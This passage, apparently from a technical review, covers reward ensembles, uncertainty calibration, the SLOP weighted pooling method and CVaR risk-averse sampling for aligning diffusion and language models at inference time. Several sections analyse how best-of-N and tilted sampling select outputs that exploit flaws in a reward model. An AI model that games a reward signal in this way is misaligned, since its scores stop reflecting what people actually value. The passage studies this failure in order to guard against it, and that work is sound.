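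Hong et al. and Ban et al. changed the weights of their generators, so their win rates don't predict what a sampler with a fixed base model would achieve. Their findings about the scorers still apply, because a scorer that can't distinguish a damaged image from a clean one in training can't do so in best-of-N either. A sampler with many candidates could therefore benefit from the same detectors.

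The veto also works in best-of-N. A user can subtract the candidates' average preference score from each score, then set any positive result to zero if a detector flags the image. To check for drift towards photographs, the detector compares the image with one from the original model, which is easy to obtain when the base model hasn't changed. Gradient guidance can't use a yes-or-no veto. It could use the detector's probability, but that would make the detector another optimization target.

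There is less evidence on whether people prefer the images when a sampler uses an ensemble to choose or steer them. Ma and colleagues used a language model to judge the results of their rank average. In the TextNorm study, a combination of ImageReward and PickScore agreed well with human labels, but TextNorm also corrects each model's scores, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of combining the models.

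Ba and colleagues list ReNO, a noise optimisation method, among those that can optimise several rewards together. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran ReNO with one reward at a time, so their results don't show whether combining rewards reduces the drift in race and gender. Combining HPSv2 with ImageReward seems unlikely to remove the drift, since both favoured White people.

### How well calibrated the uncertainty is

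A spread penalty is only as good as the spread. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of language reward models:

- several small output networks on top of one frozen language model
- several sets of lightweight weight changes (adapters) to the language model
- repeated predictions with parts of the network switched off at random
- a Bayesian linear output layer, whose uncertainty grows for inputs unlike the training data

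A model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer wins about 70% of the time. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was below 0.1 for all four methods in the two model sizes that the study examined in detail. The ends of the confidence intervals were off by less than 0.01 on average, but this measure counts only intervals that are too narrow, so even a useless interval from 0 to 1 would have no error.

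No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting network often mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Smaller networks tended to be slightly overconfident when they gave a definite answer.

These tests used ordinary pairs of answers, without any optimisation. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, 1% of outputs exploit the reward model, so about 2% of random pairs contain an exploit. Even if the reward model were completely confident in the wrong answer for every such pair, this would add at most 0.02 to the calibration error. A reward model could therefore pass a calibration test and still be confidently wrong about most of the outputs that best-of-100 selects.

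For images, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, trained a network that predicts both a score and its variance from a partly denoised image. It gives the preferred image in a pair the probability

Φ(m / √S)

where m is the difference between the two scores, S is the sum of their variances and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. With m = 1, the probability is 84% if S = 1 and 69% if S = 4. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, training raises the variance, and when it ranks a pair correctly, training lowers it. One comparison constrains only the sum of the two variances, so the network has to learn from many pairs which kinds of image are hard to judge.

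The variance starts from a term that grows with the noise level, and the network adds an amount specific to each image. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its backbone, the model agreed with people on 73.5% of pairs, averaged over four benchmarks. An earlier model that used only the noise level reached 71.5%. The higher agreement shows better ranking, but it doesn't test whether the variances are accurate.

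When fine-tuning a generator, Li and colleagues give more weight to images whose score has a smaller standard deviation than the batch average. A guided sampler could weight the reward's gradient in the same way. This would make the gradient smaller for uncertain images without changing its direction.

*RewardUQ* distinguishes noise in people's choices from uncertainty caused by limited data. A variance learned from comparisons estimates the first, while the disagreement in an ensemble estimates the second. A network may therefore predict a large variance for two ordinary pictures that divide opinion and a small one for a strange picture unlike its training data. HPSv3's predicted spread, also learned from comparisons, has the same limitation.

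### SLOP

A plain average gives every model the same weight, including models that are useless for the task. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead learn the weights from a small set of outputs with known true rewards. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. Its simplest form adds one parameter, α, to the reward-tilted distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x)^α · exp(λ r(x))

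The parameter works like an inverse temperature for the base model. If one output is twice as likely as another under the base model, α = 2 makes it four times as likely before the reward has any effect, while α = 0 ignores the base model's preferences. With several models, the distribution becomes

q(x) ∝ exp(ω₁s₁(x) + ω₂s₂(x) + … + ωₘsₘ(x))

where sᵢ is the log-probability from a generative model or the score from a reward model, and ωᵢ is its weight. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

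The sampler draws N outputs from the first generative model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Σ ωᵢsᵢ − s₁). The s₁ term is subtracted because the candidates already come from that model. To set the weights, the method scores candidates for a few hundred prompts with every model, looks up their true rewards, and uses gradient ascent to raise the average true reward of the selected outputs. With α fixed at 1 and a single reward whose weight can't be negative, this is essentially HedgeTune, which adjusts only how strongly to select.

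Wang and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. They paired a vision-language model that had 63.4% accuracy with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. After calibration on 200 questions, the combination generally did at least as well as either model alone on the remaining 4,041. As the reward model got worse, its weight fell towards zero. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, the weight became negative because a high reward was then evidence against an answer.

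The second test used school mathematics problems and four language models. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and all four scored each answer by the probability they assigned to its text. SLOP usually beat best-of-N, whether best-of-N used one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four. The results suggest that much of the benefit came from learning which model to trust. When Gemma 3, which was right 43.7% of the time by itself, wrote the answers, its learned weight was about zero, while Phi-3.5, the strongest model at 81.5%, had a weight of 33.9. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers, all the methods finished within a few points of one another.

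Learned weights can also remove some shared errors. Suppose one image scorer gives V + 2F and another gives V + F, where V is the true value and F is an unwanted preference for saturated colours. Their mean is V + 1.5F, but twice the second minus the first is V. This works only if the flaw affects the two models to different degrees and shows up in the calibration data. In this case, it also multiplies the variance of independent noise by five. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of correlation within the ensemble to future work.

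Neither test involved a diffusion model. The reward weights would carry over to best-of-N on images, given enough human ratings to calibrate them. Tempering the base model is harder because a diffusion sampler doesn't produce a log-probability for each finished image, and calculating one takes extra work. A more probable image also isn't necessarily better.

### Conditional Value-at-Risk

The methods so far change how the sampler scores an output. In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu instead keep a single reward model and change the objective. Ordinary tilting raises the average reward but can leave a few very poor outputs, so their objective gives extra weight to the worst outputs.

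Let the cost c(x) be the reward with its sign reversed. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost of the worst 1 − β of outputs, so at β = 0.8 it covers the worst fifth. It has a convenient formula:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(c(x) − η, 0)] / (1 − β)

The minimum occurs when η is the cost that separates the worst fifth from the rest. Liang and Yu minimise (1 − w) times the average cost plus w times the CVaR, with the usual KL penalty. For a fixed threshold η, this is ordinary tilting with an adjusted cost:

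c_η(x) = (1 − w) · c(x) + w · (η + max(c(x) − η, 0) / (1 − β))

With w = 1 and β = 0.8, the adjusted cost is the same for all outputs with a cost below η, and it rises by five for each unit of cost above η. Existing samplers such as SVDD can use the adjusted cost without other changes.

The remaining problem is to choose η. The best value minimises

G(η) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λ · c_η(x))]

where the expectation is over the base model's outputs. One batch of these outputs is enough to estimate G at every η. Liang and Yu use a ternary search, which evaluates G at one third and two thirds of the current range and drops the outer third next to the worse point. After ten rounds, less than 2% of the original range remains.

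The search is reliable only if G has a single local minimum, but G can have several. Adding (κ/2) · (η − η₀)², where η₀ is a fixed centre, guarantees a single minimum if κ is larger than λw² / (4(1 − β)²). For w = λ = 1 and β = 0.8, this guarantee requires κ to exceed 6.25. The synthetic experiments used κ = 0.02, far below that threshold, although the results were nearly the same for every κ from 0 to 0.2.

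In theory, risk aversion also makes value errors more harmful. Liang and Yu bound the distance between the actual and intended distributions with a formula similar to Madhow and colleagues'. If λ times the reward lies between −1 and 1, the bound multiplies the value error by 3.7 for ordinary tilting and by about 11,000 for pure CVaR at β = 0.8.

In a two-dimensional test with heavy-tailed data, 19.4% of the base model's outputs exceeded a high-cost threshold, compared with 1.95% for SVDD and none in the sample for the CVaR version. The CVaR version also reduced the average cost from 0.71 to 0.59, even though ordinary SVDD targets the average directly. Part of this gain may come from stronger optimisation, since the adjusted cost is five times as steep for poor outputs. However, the CVaR version also had fewer costly outputs at each of four values of λ.

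For images, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "cat". One reward favoured small image files and the other was an aesthetic score.

| Reward | Method | Average reward | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small files | Base model | −96.0 | −123.4 |
| Small files | SVDD | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| Small files | SVDD with CVaR | −67.1 | −78.4 |
| Aesthetic score | Base model | 5.88 | 5.46 |
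| Aesthetic score | SVDD | 5.92 | 5.52 |
| Aesthetic score | SVDD with CVaR | 5.93 | 5.53 |

The improvement was clear for file size, and prompts for a dog and a rabbit gave similar results. For aesthetics, CVaR added only about 0.02 points to the worst fifth, probably too little for anyone to see. The same reward steered and scored the images, so the table doesn't show whether they looked better.

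CVaR protects against outputs that the reward model scores badly, but not against bad outputs that it scores well. In the example of a rare flaw, 1% of outputs are exploits that score 5 but have a true value of −3. With w = λ = 1 and β = 0.8, G then has two local minima. At one, the threshold is a score of about 0.6, exploits make up 3% of the samples, and the expected true value is 0.92. At the other, the threshold is a score of 5 and nearly every sample is an exploit.

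G is lower in the second valley (−0.39 against 0.44), so the exploits are the correct solution to the risk-averse problem. They all score 5, so there is no low-scoring tail. Ordinary tilting at the same λ produces 48% exploits. A search that stopped in the first valley would miss the optimum but give the user much better outputs.
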